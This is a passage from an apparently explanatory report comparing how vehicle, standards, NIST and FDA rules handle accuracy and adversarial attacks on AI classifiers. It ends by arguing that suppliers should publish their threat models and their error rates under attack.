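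*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, lists cybersecurity controls and an audited safety management system among the framework's requirements. Cybersecurity controls may not be enough against altered signs, since someone who puts stickers on a sign never touches the car's software. The general ban on unreasonable risk would then have to cover the attack. Manufacturers must also monitor their cars' performance after sale, which should help them notice when a new kind of attack begins.

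According to Bennett Jones, the rules also exclude systems that modify themselves by learning in real time. This makes a car's behaviour easier to approve, because the version on the road is the one the manufacturer tested. But it also rules out Goodfellow's suggestion that models should keep changing after release, a possible defence against repeated mistakes. A carmaker can still send out updates, but an attacker can reuse a mistake until the next update arrives.

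ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles that the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, gives carmakers more technical guidance. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. It covers dangerous behaviour that results from an AI component's errors or inadequate outputs. Developers who follow it set safety requirements, choose suitable data and assemble evidence that the component meets those requirements, but it sets no general accuracy threshold. ISO/SAE 21434, a companion standard on vehicle cybersecurity, is the main one for deliberate attacks. A company that gives the two standards to separate teams could miss the stickered sign, because the safety team may regard it as an attack and the security team may regard it as a perception error.

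### American guidance

NIST, the laboratory that tests face recognition, updated its report on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, in March 2025. The report defines the main kinds of attack, including evasion, and describes defences such as adversarial training and randomized smoothing, along with their limits. NIST warns that organisations may have to trade accuracy against robustness, but leaves that choice to them. Its guidance is voluntary and sets no threshold. The report is most useful for writing a threat model, or a contract that specifies which attacks a supplier must test for.

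The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may be sold in the United States, covers accuracy and attack mainly in separate documents. Its guidance on AI-enabled devices, published as a draft in January 2025, recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients and reporting results separately for relevant groups. That draft also lists model evasion as a security threat. The agency's cybersecurity guidance, finalized in June 2025, recommends threat modelling and security testing. Neither document is binding, but since 2023 federal law has required makers of connected devices to have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity.

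The FDA has accepted numerical targets for individual products. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation, based on a trial in which the developer aimed to exceed 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity on ordinary patients. The same year, Finlayson and colleagues reported successful attacks on their own classifier for the disease, so a program could meet such targets and still be easy to fool.

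### Whether the rules should set a number

| Rule or guidance | Status | Ordinary performance | Resistance to attack | General threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Required | Required, with adversarial examples named | None |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft; adoption expected in January 2027 | At least that of a careful human driver | Cybersecurity controls required | None |
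| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024; voluntary | Covered | Mainly left to a companion standard | None |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Published in 2025; voluntary | Outside its main subject | Describes attacks and defences | None |
| FDA guidance | AI guidance issued as a draft in January 2025; cybersecurity guidance final in June 2025; neither binding | Covered | Covered | None |

There are good reasons not to set one threshold for every system. In the examples above, the share of inputs that can be attacks before a program loses its advantage ranges from 58% to 0.06%, depending on how often attacks succeed and how much harm they do. Requiring a minimum robust accuracy at 8/255 would also encourage developers to defend against tiny pixel changes. A car could score well on that measure and still follow a misleading sign, while a guarded turnstile might be secure despite a low score.

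But "appropriate" gives suppliers too much freedom if they can also choose the attack. Regulators could leave the threshold open but standardise the evidence by requiring each supplier to publish its threat model, the error rate under the strongest attack it tried, and the number of attempts it allowed. A hospital or building owner could then combine that error rate with its own estimates of p and K to see how wrong those estimates would have to be before a person became the better choice.

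An outside evaluator who adapted the attack to the product would give a more trustworthy error rate than the supplier would. The evaluator would have to repeat the test during the product's life, especially after a new attack is published or the number of customers increases greatly.
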